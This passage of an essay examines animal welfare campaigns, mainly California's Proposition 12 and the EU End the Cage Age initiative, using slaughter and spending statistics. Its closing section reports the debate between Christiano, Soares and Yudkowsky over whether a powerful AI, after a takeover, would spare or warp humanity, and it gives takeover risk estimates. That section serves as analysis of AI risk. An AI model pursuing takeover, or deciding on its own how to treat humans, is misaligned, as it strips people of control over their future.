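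Humane World Action Fund says that more than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed federal efforts to override the state laws, and *The Save Our Bacon Act Won't Save American Farms* (Pesek, 2026) describes independent farmers across the country speaking out. The National Pork Producers Council says that more than 60,000 pork producers have urged Congress to deal with Proposition 12. Both figures come from lobbyists, and not everyone on the first list raises pigs, but most of the industry seems to have sided with the council. The farmers who had complied were still disproportionately useful to the coalition. Because these farmers opposed it, the council could not easily present the dispute as farmers against Californians, and a farm-state senator could oppose the provision and truthfully say that some farmers wanted him to.

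This support depends on compliant pork selling for a higher price. It could shrink if so many farms convert that compliant pork is no longer scarce, or if the higher price never covers the cost of the barns. Thompson has pointed to difficulties among pork producers in Pennsylvania, including some who had already invested to meet the state rules.

Once an industry has mostly switched to new standards, its companies can have a financial reason to keep them, as happened with eggs. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from under a fifth in 2018 to more than two-fifths by 2025, partly because of state laws and partly because supermarkets and restaurant chains had promised campaigners they would switch. By then, companies had spent heavily on cage-free barns, and cheap eggs from caged hens would have undercut them. The Save Our Bacon Act did not cover egg-laying hens.

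## The European citizens' campaign to ban cages

California's voters could write and pass a law on cages themselves. People who want one for the whole European Union have to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has almost the sole right to propose EU laws. About 1.4 million people did, and in 2021 the Commission agreed to propose a law, but more than five years later it had still not published a proposal.

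### What the 1999 directive left in place

The EU had restricted cages long before that. In 1999 its governments adopted a directive, a law that each member state must write into its own legislation, to end "barren" battery cages. These were bare wire cages that gave a hen less room than a sheet of A4 paper. The European Commission's *On the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) "End the Cage Age"* (2021) explains that farmers could not start using new barren cages from 2003 and had to stop using existing ones by 2012. In January 2012 the Commission opened legal proceedings against 13 member states that had not enforced the ban.

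The directive still allowed "enriched" cages, which have a perch, a nest and somewhere to scratch. Each hen gets 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. Many farmers replaced their barren cages with enriched ones, which they then had to pay off. About 135 million hens, 34.5 per cent of the EU's flock, still lived in enriched cages in 2025, according to Commission figures in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

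Other farm animals had less protection. EU law lets farmers confine a sow from a week before she gives birth until four weeks after her next mating, and keep a calf alone for its first eight weeks. It has no specific rules for rabbits, ducks, geese or quail. Some countries went further than EU law. By 2021, Austria and Luxembourg had banned enriched cages, Germany, Czechia and Slovakia had set dates for banning them, and Sweden had banned both kinds of sow crate.

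### What a citizens' initiative can compel

A *European citizens' initiative* is a formal request for the European Commission to propose a law. A committee of at least seven citizens from seven countries registers it, then has a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. If the initiative succeeds, the European Parliament holds a hearing, and the Commission must meet the organisers and publish a reply saying what it intends to do, why, and when.

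The signatures oblige the Commission to reply, but it can reply that it will do nothing. If it does propose a law, the Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it.

The charity Compassion in World Farming launched the initiative End the Cage Age in 2018, and more than 170 organisations eventually supported it. The organisers asked for a ban on cages for hens, rabbits, ducks, geese, quail and breeding birds, on crates and stalls for sows, and on individual pens for calves. By their count, 300 million animals in the EU were living in cages. According to the European Commission's follow-up page, *End the Cage Age*, they submitted 1,397,113 verified signatures in October 2020 and passed the minimum number of signatures in 18 countries. Only five earlier initiatives had reached the required thresholds.

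The signatories made up only about 0.3 per cent of the EU's population, and signing took little effort, but few members of the European Parliament saw a reason to oppose them. In June 2021 the Parliament backed the initiative by 558 votes to 37.

On 30 June the Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a law to phase out and finally ban cages for every animal the initiative named. The ban might take effect by 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Poultry Site's *Caged animal farming must end in EU, European Commission says* (2021). No other initiative has won a commitment to everything it asked for, as the law professor Alberto Alemanno points out in The Good Lobby's *Court hearing puts EU participatory democracy on trial* (2026).

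The promise left the Commission some discretion over the terms of the ban, which would depend on scientific opinions from the European Food Safety Authority, an economic impact assessment and a public consultation.

### Why the deadline passed

The scientists published their opinions on time, in 2022 and 2023. By April 2023 Commission officials had drafted a preliminary analysis of what it would cost to end cages for each kind of animal, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Leaked EU animal welfare plans* (2023). That December the Commission proposed new rules on transporting animals and on breeding dogs and cats, but none on cages.

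The politics had changed since 2021. Food prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and cage-free housing would add to farmers' costs. Several governments had told the Commission that the plan was too ambitious and had asked for extensions and exceptions. Copa and Cogeca, the main European lobby for farmers and their cooperatives, had worked to weaken it. In early 2024, a few months before European elections, farmers drove tractors into Brussels to protest low incomes and regulation. That June, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that preparatory work was under way, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confirms that preparatory work on banning cages is underway* (2024).

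Industry lobbyists certainly had access to officials, but it is not clear from what has been published whether they changed the decision or argued for a retreat that inflation had already made likely. *How the EU abandoned its cage ban promise* (2026), a hostile commentary in The European, describes a record of "delay, access and retreat" and points to meetings between officials and an industry group called European Livestock Voice. But the documents from those meetings were still being requested in March 2026.

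The industry has a reasonable case for keeping cages. They are cheap to run and easier to work with, and keeping birds indoors helps protect them from disease. Replacing cages is expensive. The European Commission's *EU strategy on livestock* (2026) cites studies, paid for by farmers' organisations, that put the investment at €2.6 billion for laying hens and €6.7 billion for pigs.

Spread over 15 years, that cost comes to about a sixth of a cent per egg and two cents per kilogram of pork, according to the same studies. However, the egg figure assumes that the cost of hen housing is shared across roughly 100 billion eggs a year, or nearly all the eggs the EU produces. Only about a third of the hens are in cages, so the farms that have to convert would face roughly three times the average cost per egg. They would have to borrow the money first, and they sell to buyers with much more bargaining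 power. The Commission acknowledges that shoppers may pay more without farmers earning any more. A reform that most shoppers would barely notice could therefore put some farmers out of business, which gives those farmers a strong reason to oppose it.

Farmers also fear that importers with lower standards will undercut them. Like the campaigners, they want imported eggs and meat to meet the same rules.

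Some food companies had the opposite complaint. Firms around the world had made more than 2,500 promises to stop using eggs from caged hens, and those reporting their progress in 2022 were 79 per cent of the way to meeting them. Compassion in World Farming (2023) argued that the Commission was letting these companies down too. Like the Californian pig farmers who had paid for bigger pens, these companies stood to gain from a law that held their competitors to the same standard.

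### The judgment of November 2026

In November 2023 the citizens' committee asked the Commission whether it still intended to propose a ban and, if so, when. It also asked to see the file on the initiative. Stella Kyriakides, the commissioner responsible, replied on 5 February 2024 that the Commission still intended to act but needed to do more preparatory work and consult further, particularly with the farming sector. She gave no date and refused access to the file.

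The committee sued in March 2024 over a reply that the Commission owed to the committee itself. It therefore did not have to establish standing on behalf of hens, a problem that defeats many cases about animals. The court let three animal welfare groups join the case in support but turned away the consumer group foodwatch and the ECI Campaign, which promotes citizens' initiatives. It considered consumer protection too broad an interest, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Decision to block certain NGOs joining landmark End the Cage Age* (2025).

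On 25 November 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to set a new timeline. The court's press release, *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (General Court of the European Union, 2026), sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. The regulation on citizens' initiatives requires the Commission to give a timeline for whatever it intends to do in response to one.
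2. This duty has no time limit. It lasts for as long as the Commission intends to act, so when one date passes, the Commission must replace it with another.
3. Without a current timeline, the Parliament cannot judge the Commission's progress and citizens cannot take an informed part in the debate.

The committee lost its claim to see the file because the judges held that the right of access does not extend to the preparation of general legislation. The committee had asked for the file after reports of lobbying by agribusiness, according to Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*. Access might have shown why the deadline was missed. Either side can appeal within two months and ten days, but only on points of law.

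Annamaria Pisapia, the committee's spokesperson, called the ruling "a historic victory for animals and for democracy in Europe" in Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). It was the first time anyone had held the Commission to account in court for a promise made in reply to a citizens' initiative.

The judgment was a much smaller victory for the animals. Gabriela Kubíková notes in The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that the Commission has to publish a date for acting, but does not have to ban cages or even keep its promise to propose a ban. It could choose a distant date or announce that it no longer intends to act. The judgment doesn't forbid such an announcement, which would be embarrassing but would end the duty to publish a date.

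Her institute also worries that the ruling will have a "chilling effect" on future promises. Officials replying to a citizens' initiative now know that a clear commitment with a date can end in court, so they may prefer a vague expression of sympathy, which probably can't. The worry is plausible, but the effect may be small, since the Commission has only once promised an initiative everything its organizers asked for. If the Commission had won, it could have let any such promise lapse without explanation, and people would have had little reason to trust the next one.

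### The plans for hens and pigs

Before the judgment, the Commission had already announced new dates in its livestock strategy of July 2026. It intended to propose new rules for laying hens and chickens raised for meat by the end of 2026. These would phase out cages, end the routine killing of male chicks (which egg producers have no use for), and set equivalent requirements for imports. A proposal to move sows from crates to pens would follow by mid-2027.

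This was narrower than the 2021 promise. The Commission now spoke of a "progressive follow-up" in sectors where the change is feasible, with long transitions and financial support. *What does the 'Livestock' Strategy really mean for animals?*, by the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, points out that the strategy has no legal force, sets no date for ending cages, and contains no plan to end them for calves, rabbits, geese, ducks and quail. The judgment may matter most for these animals. The Commission has never said that it has dropped its promise to end their cages, so it presumably now has to set a date or admit that it has dropped the promise.

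Campaigners were alarmed again on 4 November, when the European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). The document does not mention cages, according to *La UE desprioriza la posible prohibición de las jaulas* (2026), from the Spanish trade publication NeXus Avicultura. The omission proves little about hens, because the proposal on them was due in 2026, but it is a worse sign for pigs, whose proposal was due in 2027. However, the programme covers only "a limited number of key initiatives", so other proposals could still appear.

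A draft of the hen proposal leaked within days, and a spokesperson confirmed that drafts existed. According to FarmingUK, new or refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing farms would have 12 years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, some hens would remain in cages until 2040. Most hatcheries would have five years to stop killing male chicks, about 330 million of which die each year in the EU.

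The Commission provisionally estimates that all this would add 0.3 cents to the cost of producing an egg and about half a per cent to the price in shops. The long transition probably helps keep these figures low, since many farmers could use their present cages until they wore out.

The End the Cage Age coalition welcomed the draft but called 12 years "far too long". Britain plans to end enriched cages by January 2032. The coalition also has a good argument on cost. Cages that farmers installed to meet the 2012 deadline would be 28 years old by 2040, and the industry's own studies assume that new housing pays for itself over 15 years.

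The Commission was expected to present the proposal on 9 December 2026 and had not published it as of 6 December. Once it does, the Parliament and the 27 governments will negotiate the text, and farm groups will have another chance to lengthen the transition. Even on the leaked timetable, the last hens would leave their cages 22 years after the campaign began.

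## What the animal campaigns had in common and what limited them

Campaigners won a ban on commercial whaling ten years after they first proposed one, while a European ban on caging hens may take 22 years. People feel more for whales than for hens, but the campaign for hens also had wide support, including from a large majority of the European Parliament, and its supporters lacked a way to turn that support into law.

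The table compares the five cases on the five conditions that this kind of protection depends on.

| Case | Who cared | Others with power | What bound them | Cost to most of them | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty laws and legal guardians | Evangelicals, opponents of slavery, the RSPCA | Most MPs did not vote | Criminal courts, with private prosecutors | Almost nothing | Two centuries in Britain; under 20 years for Zurich's advocate |
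| US Endangered Species Act and reserves | Wildlife groups and biologists | Nearly all of Congress agreed; landowners and developers objected later | A statute that private groups can enforce | Little in 1973, but a lot later for some landowners | The Act since 1973, with looser rules now; governments have shrunk many reserves |
| Whaling ban | Campaign groups and a few governments | Most governments had no whalers; seven voted no | A treaty, backed by American trade threats | Almost nothing | Since 1986, with three countries still hunting |
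| Proposition 12 | Animal charities and committed shoppers | Most voters accepted a shared cost; pork producers sued | A ban on sales in California | Somewhat dearer eggs and pork | Since 2018, despite a Supreme Court case and attempts in Congress |
| European cage campaign | 170 organisations and 1.4 million signatories | Parliament agreed; farm groups and several governments resisted | Only a duty to reply and give a timeline | Under a cent an egg, but far more for farms with cages | No ban yet |

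### What the successful campaigns shared

The people who cared most about animals rarely had enough votes to win alone, so they relied on people who wanted something else. Some of Richard Martin's supporters hoped to improve the manners of the poor. Farmers on the Little Tennessee River wanted to save their land as well as a three-inch fish. Such allies can easily leave, as Antigua did when it changed sides on whaling.

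Each successful campaign also won a rule that applied even to people who disagreed with the campaign. Without one, California's hens would have depended on the small minority of shoppers who already bought cage-free eggs. Once a rule is in place, its opponents also bear the burden of changing it. Opponents of whaling needed three-quarters of the votes to ban commercial whaling in 1982, and whalers have since needed the same majority to lift the ban.

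Protections that were hard to undo have tended to last longer. Three American presidents in turn set or changed the boundaries of the Bears Ears monument by proclamation, but only Congress can amend the Endangered Species Act. The office of Zurich's animal advocate had so little protection that politicians abolished it by accident.

Most of the people who had to agree to the campaigns' demands gave up very little. The Endangered Species Act met serious opposition only once it began to stop projects. But asking little of people does not guarantee a win, because those who are indifferent to a cause don't much mind voting against it. Swiss voters rejected a proposal for every canton to have a lawyer for animals, although Zurich's had cost very little.

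Animals cannot report crimes, and officials often have other priorities, so someone else had to enforce the rules. The RSPCA enforced them for cattle, wildlife groups for endangered species, and the American government for whales.

We can't infer from these cases how often animal advocacy succeeds. They are well known partly because campaigners won something, and nobody has counted the campaigns that never reached a vote. The cases also cover only a small fraction of the animals that people use.

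### The animals these protections miss

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or nearly 11 for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose by about 1.85 per cent in a year, or roughly 1.6 billion animals, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent.

Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows that the annual number has risen continuously for 60 years, from fewer than 10 billion in 1961. The count excludes animals that die before slaughter, such as male chicks in the egg industry. ALV, a campaign group, calculates in *Animals in Crisis* that slaughter per person has nearly tripled in 50 years, so population growth explains only part of the rise.

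Much of the rest comes from people changing which animals they eat. A cow provides as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so a family that switches from beef to chicken, perhaps for its health or the climate, causes many more deaths. Faunalytics found that chickens and ducks consistently push the total up. People now kill 4.2 billion ducks a year, more than all the pigs, sheep and cows combined, and few campaigns mention them.

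Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* divides the recorded tonnage by the typical weight of each species and estimates that fish farms killed about 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The number grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Fishing boats catch perhaps another one to two trillion wild fish a year.

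Nobody regularly measures how many of these animals live in intensive farms. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, used official figures on farm size to estimate that 99 per cent of US livestock lived in factory farms in 2022 (Our World in Data, *How many animals are factory farmed*). In *Global farmed & factory farmed animals estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) put the worldwide share at 74 per cent of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish, but warned that the figure for land animals relies heavily on an older source whose method is unclear. The true share could be much higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be small.

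Wild animals have also done badly, though the picture is more mixed than a much-quoted statistic suggests. The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with the conservation group WWF, fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. The UN Environment Programme misreads an earlier edition in *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), writing that 73 per cent of wildlife populations "have vanished". As Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, the index averages how much each of 35,803 monitored populations has changed. Half shrank, 43 per cent grew and 7 per cent were stable.

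An average can fall that far because it is a geometric mean, which a few collapses pull down sharply. Suppose one population drops from 100 animals to 5, or 0.05 times its original size, and another grows from 100 to 120, or 1.2 times. The geometric mean of these ratios is the square root of 0.05 × 1.2, or about 0.24. The index would show a decline of about 76 per cent, even though the total number of animals fell by only 37.5 per cent and one population grew.

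The losses are still real. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) says that species are disappearing at at least 100 times the rate before humans, but that wildlife has recovered "where people have done the work". This fits the record of humpback whales.

### What the world spends

UNEP estimates that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on what it calls *nature-based solutions*, projects that protect, restore or manage ecosystems in ways that also help people. That was about 0.2 per cent of world output, which was $107.2 trillion according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The category includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment, so governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes is a closer match for conservation. That spending was about $82 billion, or 0.08 per cent of output.

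Advocates for farmed animals have far less. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* surveyed 211 organisations that spent a combined $259.6 million a year. The true total must be higher, because not every group answered. *Factory farming*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses about $400 million. The two figures are about 2.3 and 3.6 millionths of 2024 world output, which was $111.6 trillion. The lower figure is about an eighth of a cent for each land animal and farmed fish killed in a year.

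UNEP compares its figure of $220 billion with the $7.3 trillion that went to activities harmful to nature, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. The comparison is less clear than it looks because about $4.9 trillion of the larger sum is private loans, bonds and shares for industries such as utilities and mining, which also supply things that people need. The remaining $2.4 trillion is public subsidies for activities such as burning fossil fuels, overusing water and intensive farming. That is about 12 times the $197 billion that governments and other public bodies put into nature-based solutions.

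Imagine a household that earns $50,000 a year and spends it in the same proportions as the world does:

| Purpose | Share of world output | Household's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies that harm nature | 2.2 per cent | $1,120 |
| Nature-based solutions | 0.2 per cent | $103 |
| Advocacy for farmed animals | 2.3 millionths | 12 cents |
| One millionth of income, for comparison | 1 millionth | 5 cents |

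This household gives up about 0.2% of its income for nature, and each of its members still eats nearly 11 land animals a year, most of them probably from factory farms. These choices don't contradict each other, because the household makes them separately and the first does nothing to limit the second. It pays for a nature reserve because it likes tigers and wants clean rivers, and it buys chicken because chicken is cheap.

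A willingness to give up a millionth of one's resources has not been enough to get most farmed animals tolerable treatment, though some people think it would be enough for the powerful to treat the weak tolerably. It may well be enough to keep a species in existence. But people get something they want from using farmed animals, and they would have to give some of that up to treat them better.

The amount they would have to give up can still be quite small. Industry studies cited in the European Commission's livestock strategy estimate that replacing cages for laying hens and pigs would require an investment of €9.3 billion. Spread over 15 years, that is about €620 million a year, or about 0.003% of the European Union's output of some €18 trillion. This excludes interest and higher running costs. The EU could easily afford it, but has not yet passed the law.

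### Few producers, many mild supporters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often defeats a large group that would gain more in total. Each member of a group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not she helped pay for it, so she has a financial reason to pay only if her own share of the benefit is larger than her contribution.

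Suppose a welfare rule would cost an industry $100 million, including $20 million for its largest company. That company would be willing to fund a $5 million campaign against the rule on its own. Suppose also that 10 million people would each value the rule at $20. Their combined gain would be $200 million, twice the industry's loss, but no single supporter would pay $5 million to gain $20, and most would not even write a letter. The animals have the most at stake but can't contribute at all.

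Olson's theory fits the European campaign well, since the farmers' lobby kept up its pressure while most signatories did nothing further. It also helps explain the whaling vote, because few of the governments that voted yes still had whaling companies that could object.

Olson's argument fits California less well, because supporters of Proposition 12 raised far more money than its opponents. Taken strictly, the argument doesn't easily explain why anyone gives to an animal charity. The obvious explanation is that donors care about animals as well as their own share of the result. Mild supporters can also help pass a ballot measure just by voting for it. The pork industry did better once the dispute moved to the Supreme Court and Congress, where voters could not take part directly, though it has not yet won in either.

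### How the law leaves farms out

Cruelty to animals is a crime in most countries and a felony in every American state, but these laws typically exempt farm animals, according to Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of animal advocacy. Many state laws exempt any customary farming practice. In effect, the industry decides what counts as cruelty, because a practice becomes legal once enough farms adopt it. In most states, a farmer may keep thousands of sows for years in crates too small to turn around in, although someone who kept a dog that way could go to prison.

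American federal law has similar gaps. The Animal Welfare Act, which covers laboratories and zoos, excludes animals raised for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make livestock unconscious before cutting their throats, with an exception for religious slaughter. The Department of Agriculture does not count poultry as livestock under the 1958 law, and Martin's Act of 1822 also left poultry out. Birds make up about 98 per cent of the land animals that Americans slaughter.

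Fish have even less protection. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (2023), Mood, Lara and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of farmed fish had no legal protection of their welfare at slaughter, and fewer than 1 per cent had protection written specifically for fish. Specific rules matter because a method that stuns a pig does not work on a carp.

Lawmakers seem to have exempted farms because farmers would have fought the laws and few voters would have insisted on including farms. Public opinion about animal pain doesn't explain the exemptions. In a 2018 survey that Open Philanthropy cites, 62 to 79 per cent of people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that animals used for food feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do.

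### Farms that move abroad

Britain decided in 1991 to ban sow stalls, which are crates for pregnant pigs, and gave farmers until 1999 to remove them. Over the following decade, the British breeding herd shrank by about 40 per cent. Shops bought more pork from Denmark, the Netherlands and other countries where stalls were still legal, and most imported pork came from farms that would have broken British law.

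British farmers often blame the ban for this, but other things hurt them at the same time. A strong pound made imports cheap, rules that followed mad cow disease raised the cost of feed, and outbreaks of swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 closed export markets. The ban probably caused some of the decline, though nobody can say exactly how much. It clearly helped the sows that stayed in Britain, but where Danish sows kept in stalls replaced British ones, it put British farmers out of business without improving any sow's life.

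The EU narrowed the gap between its rules and Britain's when it restricted sow stalls in 2013, 14 years after Britain did. California reduced the same problem by regulating sales as well as farms.

Countries can do something similar at their borders, within limits. In 2014 the World Trade Organization accepted that the EU could ban seal products because Europeans found seal hunting immoral, but objected that the ban treated hunters unequally. The ruling gives some support to the Commission's plan to hold imported eggs to European standards. Few countries have tried this for meat, partly because such rules raise food prices and annoy trading partners.

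### Rules that farmers can ignore

Since the 1990s, EU law has banned farmers from routinely cutting off pigs' tails. Farmers do it because bored and crowded pigs bite one another's tails, and the law requires them to improve the pigs' conditions first. In most EU countries, farmers still dock the tails of more than 90 per cent of pigs. Sweden and Finland have largely ended the practice, so other countries could enforce the rule if their governments wanted to.

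Inspectors visited fewer than 3 per cent of the United Kingdom's farms in 2021, according to the Animal Law Foundation, a British charity that calculated the figure from official records. At that rate, a typical farm would wait more than 30 years for an inspection, although inspectors usually go first to farms that someone has complained about. Members of the public rarely see inside a pig shed, and several American states have made it a crime to film undercover there, though judges have struck down some of those laws.

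Private groups could fill the gap in enforcement, but they often lack the right to sue. The Endangered Species Act lets citizens sue anyone who breaks it, whereas the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act does not. A charity that learns of a badly run slaughterhouse can publish what it knows and complain to the Department of Agriculture, but then it mostly has to wait for the department to act.

### Which animals people care about

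*WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* (Pilcher, 2026) reports that wild tiger numbers have grown by more than 70 per cent in 15 years and that many African elephant populations are stable or growing. Tigers and elephants are large, handsome mammals that help charities raise money. Many frogs and freshwater mussels are in as much danger but have hardly any supporters.

Governments have the same preferences as donors. In 1996 the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman examined how American agencies divided their spending among endangered species. A species' size and whether it was a mammal or bird predicted its funding much better than how endangered it was or how few close relatives it had. The best defence of this habit is that spending on a tiger reserve also protects the less popular animals that live there, but it does little for unpopular species that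 live elsewhere, such as river mussels.

Appeal explains much less about which legal protections farmed animals get. Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants, gives rabbits as an example in Current Affairs' *Why Factory Farming is a Moral Atrocity* (2024). Many families keep these cute, furry mammals as pets, but farmers also raise them in cages, and the European Commission's latest plans would leave those cages in place. A rabbit's legal protection seems to depend more on whether somebody earns a living from it than on what the rabbit is like.

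Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, more than 500 times what the groups in Stray Dog Institute's survey spend worldwide on farmed animals. Most dog owners eat pigs, even though they clearly can care a great deal about an animal.

Professional advocates give more weight to the number of animals affected than the public does. In the survey, laying hens and chickens raised for meat together received more than 26 per cent of the spending organisations directed at particular animals, compared with 5 per cent for pigs and 2 per cent for cattle. But fish and other aquatic animals received only 11 per cent of all spending, although farms alone probably kill more fish each year than they do all land animals combined.

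### Is the movement just young?

Many advocates would answer that campaigns for farmed animals have barely started. Martin's Act is two centuries old, but most large campaigns against cages began after 2000. Farmed Animal Funders, a network of donors, estimated that the movement spent about $200 million in 2020 and was growing by 10 per cent or more a year. A later survey by Stray Dog Institute found that spending had risen about 30 per cent since 2021.

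The campaigns have also produced results. Roughly 70 million more American hens lived outside cages in 2025 than in 2018, and nearly two-thirds of hens in the EU already do.

Fur farming has declined faster. In December 2025 Poland, Europe's largest fur producer, passed a law to close its fur farms by the end of 2033, following bans in more than a dozen other European countries. Farmers worldwide killed about 140 million animals for their fur in 2014 and about 20 million a decade later. Campaigners contributed to this decline, as did falling demand in China and the coronavirus, which led Denmark to kill all its farmed mink in 2020. Fur was an unusually easy target because few people wear it and few farmers produce it. Most countries that banned fur farms still let shops sell imported fur.

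Attitudes may be changing ahead of behaviour. The forum post *Vegans are down animals are up* argues that animal rights are more popular in the United States than ever, even though veganism has lost ground. It explains the difference by saying that people don't shop according to their moral beliefs, and the vote-buy gap in California supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, meat sales are a poor guide to how people would vote on a well-designed law.

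But the number of animals slaughtered is still rising. The increase in 2024 alone was more than 20 times the number of American hens that left cages in seven years, though the comparison is a little unfair because a chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks and a laying hen for well over a year. Faunalytics finds that slaughter of land animals is growing by a smaller percentage each year. If advocates' spending kept growing by 10 per cent a year and slaughter by 1.85 per cent, spending per land animal would double in about nine years, from 0.3 cents to 0.6.

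The reply is fairly convincing for laying hens and mink in rich countries, and much weaker for fish and for chickens raised for meat. It is weakest in Asia, which has most of the world's fish farms. China slaughters nearly twice as many land animals as the United States, and most of its laying hens live in cages. Organisations based in Europe and Northern America account for 94 per cent of the spending that Stray Dog Institute recorded, and they spend about 90 per cent of their money in their own regions.

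## The dispute over whether AI systems would care even slightly about people

People spend only a small share of their wealth on animals, and most farmed animals live badly. But a very powerful AI system might be able to keep everyone on Earth alive with a far smaller share of its resources. *Slight caring* means being willing to give up a very small share of one's resources, such as a millionth, to protect others. Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could well care this much about people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think they almost certainly won't, at least not in a form that people would want.

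Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called a takeover something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He badly wants to avoid a takeover, and his argument about kindness concerns what would happen to people after one.

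### Christiano's argument

Christiano set out the argument in an online exchange with Soares in 2023. He used "kindness" to mean respecting the wishes of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, not enjoying their company. Someone who just likes the look of cows might be happier with better-looking cows, while a kind person wants the existing cows to get what they want.

He thinks people are kind in this sense, though not very. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on giving weak creatures what they want, and that it kills cows only because it gets something worthwhile in return. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People readily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

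He also puts what AI systems would gain by killing everyone at roughly a trillionth to a billionth. An AI might therefore need only a millionth of human kindness to leave people alive. Anyone who is 90 per cent sure that AI systems will be less kind than that has to explain why the one intelligent species we know of is at least a million times kinder.

Christiano also argues from the messiness of minds. People's values are a jumble that varies from person to person and within each person, and he expects an AI's values to be a jumble too. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that a few of them are kind. Suppose it has *n* preferences, each with a chance *p* of favouring weak creatures. The chance that at least one does is

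1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If, for illustration, *p* is one in a thousand, this comes to about 63 per cent for a mind with 1,000 preferences and more than 99 per cent for one with 5,000. The formula assumes that the preferences are independent. If they all came from one training process that produced no kindness, having more of them would not make kindness more likely. Christiano accepts that the argument weakens as preferences become more correlated.

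Yudkowsky replied that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours and were not clever enough to track exactly who was related to them or owed them something. They understood other people by imagining themselves in their place, and later they acquired religions. An AI would have a different history. Christiano thinks this list supports his own case. If ten unrelated things each made people a little kinder, there are many routes to kindness, and another sort of mind would probably find some of its own. Training could supply several. Models learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind. Developers also reward models for treating users well, whereas nobody tried to make humans kind to cows.

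He concedes that evolution mostly shaped people before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness lowered a system's score, enough training would eventually remove it. This concession probably matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers now train models heavily on long tasks that reward finishing but not consideration for bystanders.

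### Ways of caring that people would hate

Soares, for his part, conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on what people want, in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of enjoying the future. But he thinks "precisely the right way" is a very small target. For example, an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences could reasonably let the baby grow up or not, because the baby has no opinion on the matter.

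Soares and Yudkowsky's If Anyone Builds It website lists many other ways an AI could go wrong. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber us. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

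Another argument is that an AI with a small preference for preserving people would have other aims too, and would probably want to change people in some ways. Conservationists who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites, because they also dislike suffering. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected it to build an improved imitation of us, which he did not count as our survival.

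Soares doubts that even people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. He suspects that people who met a young alien civilisation would behave the same way.

Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. He imagined weak but talkative aliens debating what humans would do to them. One alien hopes we will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another predicts we will transform their society in a way they find as bad as murder. Christiano sides with the first alien because most people's idea of respect includes letting others run their own lives, though he thinks a few utilitarians might not ask the aliens what they want.

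The exchange slightly changed the views of Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He came to think it more likely than before that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, and he was unsure whether he would put the chance of people ending up dead above 90 per cent.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry, that an AI's kindness toward people might not last as it learned more about the world. People once cared what the gods of the sky wanted, he argued, but stopped when they no longer believed in such gods, and did not feel they had become less caring. An AI might come to see "what humans want" as a similar confusion. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that by this logic people who thought hard enough would choose to end human life and put the resources to better use, which he found implausible.

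### What carers have done to animals

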